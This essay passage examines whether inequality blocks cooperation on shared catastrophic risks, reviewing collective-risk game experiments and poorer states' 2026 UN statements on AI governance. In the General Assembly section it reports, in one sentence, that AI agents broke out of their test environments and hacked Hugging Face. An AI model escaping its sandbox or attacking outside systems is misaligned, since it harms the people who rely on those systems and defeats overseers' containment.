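The models also treat each country as one decision-maker with one level of consumption. Jones's remark about poor Americans shows the weakness of this assumption, since by his reasoning they should differ from rich Americans about AI much as poor countries differ from rich ones. People with influence over the government will also count for more in a country's decisions than the average citizen. The United States and Australia were not short of money for other needs, but they stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. Anomaly suspects this was partly because energy companies that stood to lose business pressed their governments.

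Unequal exposure to harm may be the most important omission. Jones, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, considers catastrophes that kill everyone or do equally complete and permanent damage, and Sloev and Lianos give both parties the same taste for protection. An engineered epidemic that kills millions but not everyone would probably do most damage where hospitals are fewest. We can represent this by making the poor party, with 8, care twice as much about protection, so that its utility is 2 ln B + ln c, and leaving the rich party, with 12, as before. Without an agreement, each now contributes 4, which is half of what the poor party has and a third of what the rich party has. A rule that each must give half would leave the poor party's contribution unchanged and raise total protection from 8 to 10. But the rich party's consumption would fall from 8 to 6 and its B × c from 64 to 60, so it would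 be the rich party that refused.

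## Experiments with unequal players who must avert a loss together

The cost-sharing models assume that each party pays only when paying leaves it better off. People often pay more or less than this assumption predicts, and since 2008 researchers have run experiments in which groups of volunteers use real money to try to avert a shared loss. In many of these experiments, some players start richer than others. A lottery usually decides who starts richer, so wealth is the only systematic difference between the richer and poorer players.

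### The collective-risk game

Most of the experiments use the collective-risk game from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). In the original version, six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, everyone keeps their remaining money. If it holds less, a random draw decides whether they all lose it.

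The simplest way to succeed is for everyone to pay €2 a round, which leaves each player with €20. Whether that is a good deal depends on the chance of losing, which Milinski and colleagues set at 90%, 50% or 10%. A player in a group that pays nothing keeps an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Even at 90%, where paying is plainly better, only about half the groups reached the target.

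Players have less reason to free ride here than in the alliance model. If the other five players are certain to pay €100 between them, a sixth who holds back the last €20 puts everyone's savings at risk, including their own. The hard part is agreeing on who pays how much. Six equal players can simply pay €20 each, but unequal players may have no obvious way to divide the total.

### Rich players who had paid nothing so far

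*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) was among the first studies to give players unequal amounts. In it, 240 students in Magdeburg played with a 50% risk, and the computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds. It took €2 a round from each player in equal groups, but in unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three. When players began choosing for themselves in round 4, the "poor" had €28 left and the "rich" had €40, while the shared account held €36 in both kinds of group. The design imitates climate change, where the countries that grew rich also used up most of the atmosphere's room for emissions.

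If everyone then paid €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, the group would reach €120 exactly, and the rich would end with €26 each and the poor with €14. If nobody paid, the rich could expect €20 each and the poor €14. Equal payments would thus leave the rich €6 better off and the poor no better off, much like the equal sacrifice that the poorer party refuses in Sloev and Lianos's model. For all six to finish with about €20, the rich had to pay around €3 a round and the poor around €1.

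Five of ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of ten unequal groups did. In another twenty groups, players could announce how much they intended to pay, once after round 3 and again after round 7. The pledges were not binding, but players largely kept them, and seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups reached the target. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports a later experiment in which simple messages improved results even in culturally mixed groups, but had no effect on genuine free riders.

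With only ten groups of each kind, a gap as wide as five against two would turn up by chance about a third of the time even if inequality made no difference.

In unequal groups that succeeded, the rich paid an average of €3.17 in the first round in which players chose their contributions, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end of the successful games, rich and poor had each paid about €20, including what the computer took, so the rich had given up their entire head start. The failed groups collected €93 on average. Rich players accounted for about four fifths of the difference in the amount collected between successful and failed groups, and Tavoni and colleagues concluded that the poor will not compensate when the rich do too little. However, early generosity was not randomly assigned, so it may have been partly a sign of a cooperative group rather than the cause of its success.

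Players' opinions about fairness followed their own interests. Afterward, 90% of poor players said the rich should pay more in the free rounds, but only 62% of rich players agreed.

### Poor players who gave the larger share

A later experiment found almost the reverse. In *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023) recruited 240 people online and put them in groups of four, two with £20 each and two with £10 each. The target was £30, the risk of losing everything was 50%, and each player could pay £0, £0.75 or £1.50 in each of ten rounds.

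Before the game, players said what total contribution they thought would be fair from a rich player and from a poor one. The average answers were £7.50 from the rich, or 37.5% of their wealth, and £4.04 from the poor, or 40.4%. A group that paid these amounts would collect about £23 and miss the £30 target. The players had just answered a test question about how much each had to pay on average, so they probably had not misunderstood the game. Half named amounts that added up to exactly the target, 42.4% named too little, and 7.6% named more than enough.

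Some of these judgments were self-serving. Among rich players, 31.5% thought the poor should give a larger share of their wealth than the rich, compared with 15.0% of poor players. Among poor players, 23.0% thought the rich should give the larger share, compared with 7.2% of rich players.

Once the game started, rich and poor players both gave more than they had called fair. The rich gave 47.6% of their money and the poor 62.3%, and about four fifths of the groups succeeded. Rich players gave modestly more in groups that succeeded than in groups that failed (49.4% against 40.6%), while the gap among poor players was much larger (67.8% against 40.0%). The poor had a third of the money but accounted for roughly three fifths of the difference, in pounds, between what successful and failed groups gave.

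Successful groups also ended up more unequal. Malthouse and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.17 at the start and would have stayed there if everyone had given the same share of their money. It rose to 0.30 in successful groups and to 0.20 in failed ones, measured before the draw that decided whether the failed groups lost their money.

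Contributions were similar regardless of how the rich players got their money. In some groups the £20 went to the players who did best at mental arithmetic, in others to the winners of a lottery, and in the rest players knew only that it was one or the other. But no player got rich at another's expense, which is the kind of grievance Parks and Roberts describe in climate talks.

The poor players' generosity is real but easy to overstate, because everyone chose from the same three amounts. A player who picked the middle amount every time would pay £7.50 in total, which is 37.5% of a rich player's money and 75% of a poor player's. Four such players would reach the £30 target exactly, so many poor players may have picked the middle amount simply because it was the easiest rule that worked. The rich also paid more in pounds, about £9.50 against £6.20 for the poor.

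Poor players in successful groups accepted a worse deal than someone maximizing expected earnings would. They kept about £3.20 on average, while a poor player in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep £5. But a cautious person could reasonably prefer a certain £3.20 to a coin toss between £10 and nothing, so caution may explain part of what looks like generosity.

Poor players also gave a larger share of their money than rich players when Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues ran the game with 324 people aged 11 to 73 at a fair in Barcelona (*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, 2018). In the unequal groups, the six players started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60, and the risk of loss was 90%. The poorest gave 71.4% of their money and the richest 46.6%. A small number of players gave far more than half of their money, and all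 of them had started with low endowments. Among players who started with €60, those who firmly agreed that contributions should be proportional to wealth gave less (€2.60 a round) than those who did not (€3.05).

At a 90% risk, paying that much was sensible even for a selfish person. The poorest players kept about €6, whereas they would have kept an average of €2 if they had paid nothing and the group had failed. Their payments caused only part of the rise in inequality. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.18 to 0.35 in unequal groups, but it also rose from 0 to 0.18 in groups that started out equal, because some people gave more than others.

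These two experiments contradict the simplest version of the claim, in which the poorer side holds back and the common effort fails. They fit better with a version in which the poorer side pays as long as the richer side pays something too. In Magdeburg, the rich players had paid nothing for three rounds while the poor paid the maximum, and the poor would not make up the shortfall.

### Why the experiments disagree about success

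Neither experiment can show whether inequality makes failure more likely. Malthouse and colleagues had no groups of equal players for comparison, and every group in the Barcelona experiment reached the target, whether its players were equal or unequal.

The best evidence against Tavoni's result comes from *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (Waichman, Requate and colleagues, 2019), an experiment with 510 students in Kiel and Rostock. In each group of six, either three players had €48 and three had €32, or all six had €40. If a group contributed less than €120 in total, it faced a two-thirds chance of losing three quarters of the money it had kept. Unequal groups succeeded more often than equal ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Waichman and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments, by Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013) and by Brown and Kroll (2017), which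 had conflicting results.

| Experiment | Equal groups that succeeded | Unequal groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues, no pledges | 50% | 20% |
| Tavoni and colleagues, with pledges | 70% | 60% |
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | 87% | 62% |
| Brown and Kroll, fixed risk | 60% | 70% |
| Brown and Kroll, risk depends on payments | 25% | 55% |
| Waichman and colleagues | 38% | 57% |
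| Vicens and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

Some of this disagreement is probably due to chance. When Tavoni's groups without pledges are combined with Waichman's, 13 of 31 equal groups and 14 of 31 unequal groups succeeded. Waichman's unequal groups also did about as well as unequal groups in other studies, so part of what needs explaining is why the equal groups did unusually poorly.

The size of the gap cannot explain the difference, because it was almost the same in both experiments (€40 to €28 in Magdeburg, €48 to €32 in Kiel and Rostock). The difference more likely came from what each design made look fair. In Waichman's version, every player divided a tenth of their starting money in each round, so a rich player had €4.80 to divide and a poor one €3.20. If everyone paid in half of that each round, they all gave the same share and the group reached its target. Neither rich nor poor players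 did worse on average than if nobody had paid.

In the Magdeburg experiment, rich and poor players had the same three options, but the poor had already paid and the rich had not. Players could reasonably think that everyone should pay €2 from now on, which favored the rich, or that the rich should first catch up, which favored the poor.

In Waichman's successful unequal groups, the rich supplied 61% of the money, almost exactly their 60% share of the wealth. The groups took time to reach this split, since only 27% of players chose the proportional amount in the first round.

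Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation directly in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, with 558 people playing in pairs. Each pair tried to reach a threshold to earn a reward, rather than to avert a loss. Each person played twenty rounds with one partner, then twenty more with a new partner and the roles reversed.

In some pairs, one player had two or three times as much money as the other. In other pairs, both players had the same amount, but one player's contributions counted two or three times as much. Players could consider it fair to give equal sums or to give equal shares of their money, but these two rules conflict only when the players have different amounts.

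Pairs with unequal productivity reached the threshold about 90% of the time, roughly as often as fully equal pairs. Pairs with unequal money did worse, but they did hardly worse when the rich player had three times as much as the poor player than when they had twice as much. Afterward, most players said equal shares were the fairest rule, but only about a quarter of the pairs with unequal money paid that way. When these pairs failed, usually either the rich player or both players had given less than half of their money. The poor player alone was at fault in only a clear minority of failures.

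Inequality therefore seems to do harm in these games by making it unclear what each side owes. That agrees with Sloev and Lianos's point about rival fairness rules, and it would explain why pledges nearly closed the gap in Magdeburg. It may not explain the drop that Burton-Chellew and colleagues found.

The evidence is more consistent for games with no target. In a linear public goods game, each euro a player contributes returns less than a euro to that player but more than a euro to the group, so a selfish player contributes nothing. *Cooperation across the inequality divide* (Suchon and Théroude, 2025) pooled 24 such experiments with 7,650 participants and found that inequality lowers contributions, and that more inequality lowers them further. Poor players gave about the same share of their money as members of equal groups, however unequal their own group was. Rich players gave a smaller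 share, and that share shrank as inequality grew. Suchon and Théroude suggest that people like to match the share others give, but that matching it costs rich people more money.

A danger that worsens gradually is more like these games than like a game with a sudden threshold. For such dangers, the experiments support the claim that inequality reduces cooperation, but the rich players are the ones who reduce their contributions.

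### Unequal exposure to the loss

Waichman and colleagues also tested what happens when some players stand to lose more than others. When all six players had €40 but three stood to lose 90% of their savings and three only 60%, two thirds of the groups succeeded, the highest success rate in the experiment. Players mostly ignored the difference and paid equal amounts.

They then combined both kinds of inequality in groups of six students. The poor players had €32 and could lose 90% of what they kept, while the rich had €48 and could lose 60%. A player who cared only about average earnings would pay at most €19.20 in either position. Six such players would raise €115.20, just short of the target, so none of them should pay anything. Yet 59% of the groups succeeded, and the rich covered 60% of the cost. Burton-Chellew and colleagues, by contrast, found that groups succeeded considerably less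 often when the rich faced less risk than the poor. It is therefore still unsettled whether richer parties will pay for protection that mainly benefits others.

### When nobody knows where the danger point is

All of these groups knew exactly how much they had to pay to avert the loss, but nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, or how many laboratories can handle a lethal virus before it escapes from one of them.

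Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied this kind of ignorance with 240 people at an Australian university. Each group had six equal players with $40 each, who would lose 90% of what they kept if the group missed its target. Ten groups knew that the target was $120. The other thirty knew only that the computer would draw it at random between $0 and $240 after the game. Halfway through, twenty of these groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

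| What the players knew | Average total paid | Chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Target is $120 | $119 | 90% |
| Target is between $0 and $240 | $101 | 42% |
| Range narrows to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Range narrows to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

Uncertainty cut the chance of safety by more than half in groups with no inequality, but people still cooperated. Complete safety could have cost a group $240, all the money it had. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group acting purely in its joint interest would pay about $107 and accept a 56% chance of disaster, so the real groups came close to the best they could do.

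Failure is harder to excuse in the groups that received the more precise warning, because they could have made themselves completely safe for $22 per player, only $2 more than an equal share of $120. Two groups in ten did so. The more precise warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but the rise in the probability of safety from 42% to 61% could be due to chance.

An earlier one-round experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) found that uncertainty about the target had a more harmful effect. When players knew the target, 80% of groups avoided the loss. That fell to 40% when the target could lie anywhere from 145 to 155, and to zero when the range was 140 to 160.

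The pledges that helped unequal groups in Magdeburg may also be less useful when the danger point is unknown. In the Australian experiment, where every group could make pledges, players proposed, pledged and paid about the same amounts when the target was certain. When it was very uncertain, they pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged.

Brown and Kroll found that inequality did not reduce contributions, even when the target was uncertain. If the same is true of governments, equally rich states would still find it hard to agree on limits for AI, because they would not know how much restraint is enough.

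### From players to governments

It is hard to generalize from these games to diplomacy, partly because the stakes are so small. Malthouse and colleagues paid an average bonus of less than £7, and they warn that people might behave differently if failure meant more than losing a small sum.

The "poor" players in these experiments are not poor. Someone who is given £10 instead of £20 has no hungry children to feed or interest to pay. The experiments therefore test inequality without poverty, and cannot show whether urgent needs make a government neglect shared dangers, which is the first step in the claim.

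The gaps in these experiments were also much smaller than the real one. The richest player had between 1.4 and 3 times as much as the poorest, while the richest region's income is thirteen times the poorest's. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), a mathematical analysis of repeated games, found that cooperation becomes impossible when one player holds most of the resources, because that player gains too little from the others' future contributions to justify continuing to contribute. As in the pooled experiments, a very wide gap weakens the richer side's reasons to cooperate. The analysis also found that some inequality can help when players differ in other ways, such as how productive they are.

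Paying money is also different from giving up a technology. In the game, a generous player can replace what a selfish one withholds, which is how poor players rescued their groups. A fund for disease surveillance works in roughly the same way, since a euro from one state buys as much testing as a euro from another. Restraint in building frontier AI works differently because it is a weakest-link good, meaning that nobody can make up for one developer that races ahead. A state that gives up a weapon may also fall behind a rival that keeps it, whereas a player who pays €4 loses only that money.

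Players in these experiments share a single goal. They all know that the loss is real, how likely it is and, in most versions, what would prevent it. With AI, governments disagree about all three, and some expect to gain from the technology that others want to restrict.

Diplomats also answer to people at home. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016) describes an experiment with 630 German students in which some groups chose representatives to play for them. These groups favored people who pressed the other side into cooperating. A country might therefore send a tough negotiator even if its citizens would be generous as individuals.

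No player in these games has the veto that a consensus rule gives every state. A poor player who distrusts the rich can refuse to contribute, but the others may still reach the target.

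## What poorer states say about AI at the UN

The UN has lately given poorer states more occasions to speak about AI. In September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that called for a scientific panel on AI and a yearly conference on governing it. The first conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

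A speech shows which priorities a government wants to be known for, and often its opening position in a negotiation, but not what it would settle for. A state that hopes to get money or technology in return for accepting safety rules would be foolish to sound eager for them. Governments risked especially little by what they said in Geneva, because the Dialogue cannot bind anyone. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, concludes that the Dialogue has no hold over the United States or China and will be most useful for making other countries' rules compatible.

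### The G77's four statements

Uruguay's delegation, speaking in Geneva for the Group of 77 and China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (*Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026). The South Centre, a research body run jointly by developing countries, used almost the same words in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

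The group made four requests:

1. States should make capacity-building a permanent part of cooperation on AI, including technology transfer and support for universities, research centers and regulators.
2. They should put voluntary financing for this work into practice.
3. The yearly Dialogue should help countries find partners and expertise as well as exchange views.
4. The scientific panel, the Dialogue and the UN's agencies should work together more closely.

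Safety takes up about 50 of the speech's roughly 1,400 words, in a paragraph near the end. The group endorsed safe and secure AI, human oversight and safeguards against bias, and said countries would need "concrete support" to apply these principles. It did not mention AI escaping human control, or people using AI for cyberattacks or to build weapons.

The scientific panel had raised these dangers only days earlier, in the preliminary report it published on 1 July. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) lists cyberattacks and a "superintelligence" that people might struggle to control among the risks the panel identified. The G77 welcomed the report for confirming what developing countries had long said about the concentration of computing power and expertise, but did not address the rest of it.

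The G77 had also given three statements earlier in the year, while states were planning the Dialogue. In January, it asked for finance, capacity-building and technology transfer and did not mention safety. In April, it listed subjects that it thought the draft program left out or covered too thinly, including development, finance, environmental damage, jobs and "unilateral coercive measures", a UN phrase for sanctions that some states impose without the Security Council. The list did not include safety, but the group may have seen no need to ask for it, since it thought the proposed themes already covered every topic the General Assembly had set.

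The G77 said the most about safety at a meeting on that subject in May, but much of what it said was about what safety rules should not do. It opposed a single model for all countries, standards that many governments lack the capacity to apply, and new barriers for developing countries. It also asked for technology on "concessional and preferential terms", meaning at below-market prices.

This is good evidence that the G77 as a group ranks development first, as the claim's first link predicts, but weaker evidence about individual members' priorities. The G77 decides by consensus, so its texts tend to contain what all members can agree on, and they formed the group to negotiate about development. Members can sign a request for computing power whether or not they fear frontier AI.

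The G77 was not alone in giving safety a low priority. El Salvador and Estonia, one poorer state and one richer one, chaired the Dialogue and summarized it together. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which they saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for cooperation. None of the four is about the dangers of frontier models. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and human rights groups, complained in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the organizers had placed opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and rights, and had assumed that more access to AI is always good.

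### Whether "safety" means denial of access

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact. She told Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches, that Western governments and civil society groups at first treated AI mainly as a human rights issue. Many developing countries, set back by recession and then COVID, wanted to discuss how AI could speed up their development. When AI safety came up in the talks, she said, some of them asked whether it was a way to prevent access, and whether the result would resemble the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member.

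Dwan's account is one negotiator's memory, but other delegates have since said similar things in public. Orembo (2026) reports in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that Pakistan's delegate in Geneva objected to a small group of countries and companies writing the safety standards. Brazil's delegate wanted developing countries to help shape the rules instead of being "rule takers", according to the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, a machine transcript of the session on safe AI.

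Costa Rica's science minister, who co-chaired that session, said that whoever owns the computing power also has the most influence over which risks people measure, which tests they accept and which languages they test in. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The United States and China also held about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters.

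By these numbers, Western Europe and Japan are in the same position as Kenya, since they all share the 13 models that came from outside the two leading countries. The divide is therefore not between North and South. Chatham House likewise counts middle powers among the countries that depend on technology they neither develop nor fully control. Poorer states are thus objecting to an inequality that most rich states also face, although rich states have more money to spend on catching up.

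The G77 did not reject safety rules in any of its four statements. It asked for help in applying them and a part in writing them, and the South Centre specifically wanted developing countries to take part in setting "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks". A government that thought safety was only a pretext would have little reason to ask for this. Poorer states' distrust could still hold up a treaty if richer states drafted it alone, but including poorer states in the drafting might be enough to remove that obstacle.

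Dwan thinks governments have very recently moved closer to agreeing that they need to talk about safety and risk management.

### The General Assembly in September 2026

Heads of state and ministers address the General Assembly every September. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that 128 of the 194 statements in 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations in 2022. Even if every speaker from outside the G77 mentioned AI, about half of the G77's members must have mentioned it too.

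Poverty cannot explain why so few had raised AI before. Donors cut aid sharply during those four years, so if more urgent needs had been keeping AI out of the speeches, the cuts should have kept it out. The technology had changed, and its failures had become public. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Many of the 128 talked about access to AI, however, so mentioning it did not necessarily mean worrying about it.

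*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects passages from that week's speeches. The table lists nine of the countries, roughly from least to most favorable to international rules.

| Country | What its speaker said |
|---|---|
| Argentina | Governments should not regulate AI in advance, and companies that use AI agents should have limited liability |
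| Nigeria | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" |
| India | Each nation has a right to develop its own models in line with its own goals |
| Bangladesh | Developing countries need technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| DR Congo | The UN Dialogue and a fund for capacity-building deserve support |
| South Africa | Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules |
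| Barbados | Every state must have had the opportunity to shape the rules |
| Pakistan | Calls to pace frontier AI are serious, but pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping" |
| Türkiye | States should move faster toward a UN convention on AI |

These states' views on regulation do not follow income. Argentina is far richer per head than DR Congo or Bangladesh, yet its president, Javier Milei, was the most hostile to regulation. He objected to giving any government the power to limit what other people create, a reason unrelated to development needs or distrust of richer states.

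A government that speaks against alarm about AI at the UN can still write careful rules for it at home. Nigeria's Vice President Kashim Shettima came closest to the attitude that the claim attributes to poorer states, but he also acknowledged that AI could help people wage war. Nigeria's national AI strategy was one of only two that Iluobe and Selvan rated high on safety.

Pakistan's position matters more for the claim because it combines suspicion with support. The Global Observatory names Pakistan among the G77's most uncompromising members. Yet two days after Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country takes calls for pacing seriously. He worried that a few countries or companies might use a slowdown to control who gets the technology. This objection applies to one way of designing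 a slowdown, and an agreement could address it, for instance by guaranteeing access to models that have passed safety tests.

India may be harder to satisfy. A right for every nation to develop its own models is compatible with safety tests, but it conflicts with any agreement that stops more countries from building frontier models. Such a limit would be symbolic for most poorer states, since few could build a frontier model soon, but it might be a real sacrifice for India.

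Nine speeches that two journalists selected cannot represent all poorer states, and 66 of that year's statements did not mention AI. The governments that left it out may give it the least priority, or their leaders may have needed to talk about a war or a flood instead.

### What they ask for

Poorer states mostly ask for money, computing power, technology and a say in the rules. Much of what they want is modest and unlikely to spread dangerous capabilities. According to a report by Secretary-General António Guterres (UN, 2025), the least equipped countries lack reliable electricity and internet connections, usable data, trained staff and a plan. In 2024, 59% of UN member states had no national AI strategy, including 84% of the least developed countries.

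The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". A country in the lowest tier needs a small amount of local computing power, access to more through the cloud, some data in its own languages, and people who can adapt existing models. A national center would manage these resources and train staff. Nobody could train a frontier model with these resources, so a limit on frontier training would take away little that these countries have asked for.

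Open models are a more likely source of conflict. The South Centre wants states to promote open-source AI, and the UN recommends open and shared models because local developers can adapt them cheaply instead of building their own. Chatham House says the choice for many countries is between proprietary American systems and Chinese models whose parameters anyone can download. A safety agreement that stopped firms from publishing their most capable models would remove the cheaper option. The South Centre also wants technology transfer to be mandatory, which might mean sharing technology that a safety agreement would restrict.

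How much a government should give up for access to AI depends on what it expects to gain. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) cites two different forecasts. The World Bank says that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly fix gaps in power, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade, but only under the right circumstances.

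A government that believed the IMF's forecast would have good reason for caution. In the logarithmic version of Jones's model, a society that consumes a fifth as much as the United States would accept less than a 1% risk of extinction for a one-time gain of 4%. Governments that put development first may expect something closer to the World Bank's forecast. If they came to believe the IMF's smaller figure, their own priorities would give them a reason to favor restraint.

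Some countries are working together on AI rather than waiting for richer states to share theirs. Chatham House points to Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and to an African initiative that builds models in African languages and charges for them in local currencies. Pooling computing power in this way makes countries less dependent on the two leaders, but they remain far behind the frontier.

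Poorer states want a say in the rules partly as a matter of principle. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, DR Congo's foreign minister, told the Security Council that developing countries must not be "mere recipients of standards" that others wrote. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, which build frontier models, spoke at the same meeting.

Poorer states also face practical obstacles to taking part. Costa Rica's minister told the Geneva session that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. In April, the G77 had asked for travel support and for no overlapping sessions, since many of its delegations are small. A researcher from an Indian institute told the session that he was speaking for a colleague who could not get a visa in time. When the chairs called on Botswana and Togo, nobody answered, though Mastercard's representative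 was also absent. An absence caused by a visa delay may look like indifference, and richer states could fix that problem for very little money.

### The Global Fund for AI

The most specific request is for a Global Fund for AI. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended one in September 2024 "to put a floor under the AI divide". In the Global Digital Compact, member states then asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account.

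His report of July 2025 proposed an initial $1–3 billion for the fund, which would help a group of countries move out of the lowest tier over two to four years. Some might go further. Governments and philanthropists would supply most of the money. Technology companies could also donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions, and creditors could cancel debts in return for spending on AI capacity. One model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and releases money as countries meet agreed targets.

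In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). In April, the G77 complained that the fund was missing from the draft program for Geneva. In its July speech, the group did not name the fund and asked only for voluntary financing. Later that month, Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports. In mid-September, two years after the advisory body's report, he was still calling for the fund.

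The UN nonetheless counts its task as complete. The only milestone on *Objective 5.9*, a UN page that tracks this commitment, was for the Secretary-General to submit a report on financing options. He has submitted it, but the request for the report did not oblige anyone to pay.

Three billion dollars is a small sum, a little more than one day's interest on developing countries' public debt in 2025. Divided among 40 countries, it would give each $75 million, enough for a modest national center but very little compared with what leading firms spend on data centers.

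The fate of Guterres's proposed fund may matter more for poorer states' trust in richer ones than for their access to computing power. Poorer states have already seen the climate adaptation fund fall far short of their needs. If richer states cannot raise $3 billion for a fund that many governments have publicly supported, they will have a harder time convincing anyone that larger payments would follow a safety treaty. But Guterres's plan does not tie the money to any safety commitment, so even a well-funded version would not secure agreement by itself.

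### Whether poorer states are wrong to rank safety low

Some researchers think poorer states are wrong to put off dealing with highly capable AI. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, accept that poverty, conflict and weak institutions absorb much of these governments' attention. But they argue that AI able to match people at most valuable work would make these problems worse, so governments cannot wait until they have solved them.

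Their first reason is economic. Many poorer countries have grown by offering cheap labor. AI could let firms bring offshored office work home and automate it, and better robots could later do the same to factory work. Most of the profits would go to the countries that own the models.

War is a second concern. Africa, Asia and the Middle East have had the most armed conflicts over the past 40 years. In 2020 alone, about 31 involved African states. Few armed groups could build AI weapons themselves, but outside powers could supply them, as several are accused of doing with drones in Sudan. Smuggling and falling prices would spread AI weapons further. AI might also guide people without expertise through making a biological weapon.

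The same systems would help a repressive government watch and threaten its critics around the clock, without soldiers or police who might refuse an order. Little would stop it in countries where courts are weak and civil society groups are short of money. Abungu and colleagues also worry about manipulation, because people surveyed in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than those in richer countries, and because fewer adults can read in Sub-Saharan Africa (66% in 2020, compared with 89% worldwide). They also expect Western culture to crowd out others. Finally, an AI whose goals conflict with human values could kill a great many people, possibly everyone.

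These reasons differ in how well they support the conclusion. Extinction would be as bad for Norway as for Niger, so it gives poorer states no special reason for concern. The economic danger could even have the opposite effect, since a country that fears losing its call centers may decide to adopt AI as fast as it can. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, drew that lesson in September when he warned of an "artificial intelligence divide" and asked for more technology. The argument about manipulation relies on a correlation between education and resistance to false information, which may not hold for AI that can tailor its appeal to each person.

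The potential use of AI for repression gives citizens a strong reason to care about it, but a government that wants to watch its critics would see that use as a benefit. Such a government may rank safety low because it serves its rulers, however much money it has. More funding for capacity-building would not change that, and some of it might be spent on surveillance.

The argument about war seems the most persuasive, because the danger falls unequally and governments themselves fear it. A rebel group with cheap autonomous drones threatens a president as well as a village. If more poorer states came to see AI this way, they would have more to lose than richer states from having no agreement, and richer states could be the ones to hold out, contrary to the claim that poorer states would.

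### What leverage they have

Even a government that is convinced of the danger may doubt that it can do anything about it. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* identifies four ways in which some poorer states, and a few richer ones such as Singapore, could make a difference:

- They could host supercomputers or data centers that developers use to train advanced models, and set conditions for their use.
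- Workers in their territory rate AI answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to produce the kinds of answers people prefer. Governments could regulate this work.
- People in their territory could modify powerful open models in dangerous ways, so local law enforcement matters.
- They can influence treaties, as they have done before on climate change and on patents for medicines.

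The leverage a country gets from hosting data centers or supplying human raters depends on where the industry goes. Africa attracted only 3% of global data center investment in 2024, according to figures Costa Rica's minister gave in Geneva, and developers can replace human raters with AI feedback. India, Brazil and Singapore have real influence through the industry, while Malawi has almost none. Open models affect many more countries, because modifying a model takes far less money than training one. However, they give a government influence mainly as a possible weak link in an international agreement, which is hard to use in bargaining. DR Congo and South Africa hinted at another source of leverage when they linked AI to the minerals they export, including the cobalt in many batteries.

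Poorer states' influence over treaties depends on how they describe the technology. The 2023 paper notes that many of them once argued that cutting carbon emissions would hold back their growth, and that this affected how the world dealt with climate change. It also discusses what might happen if they came to see highly capable AI as crucial for their development. As of 2026, the G77 has adopted a milder version of that view. It calls AI in general a development issue, and the uses it names, such as health, education and farming, mostly need good applications of existing models. The group could therefore keep its position and still support limits on frontier AI, provided its members see development and frontier limits as separate questions.

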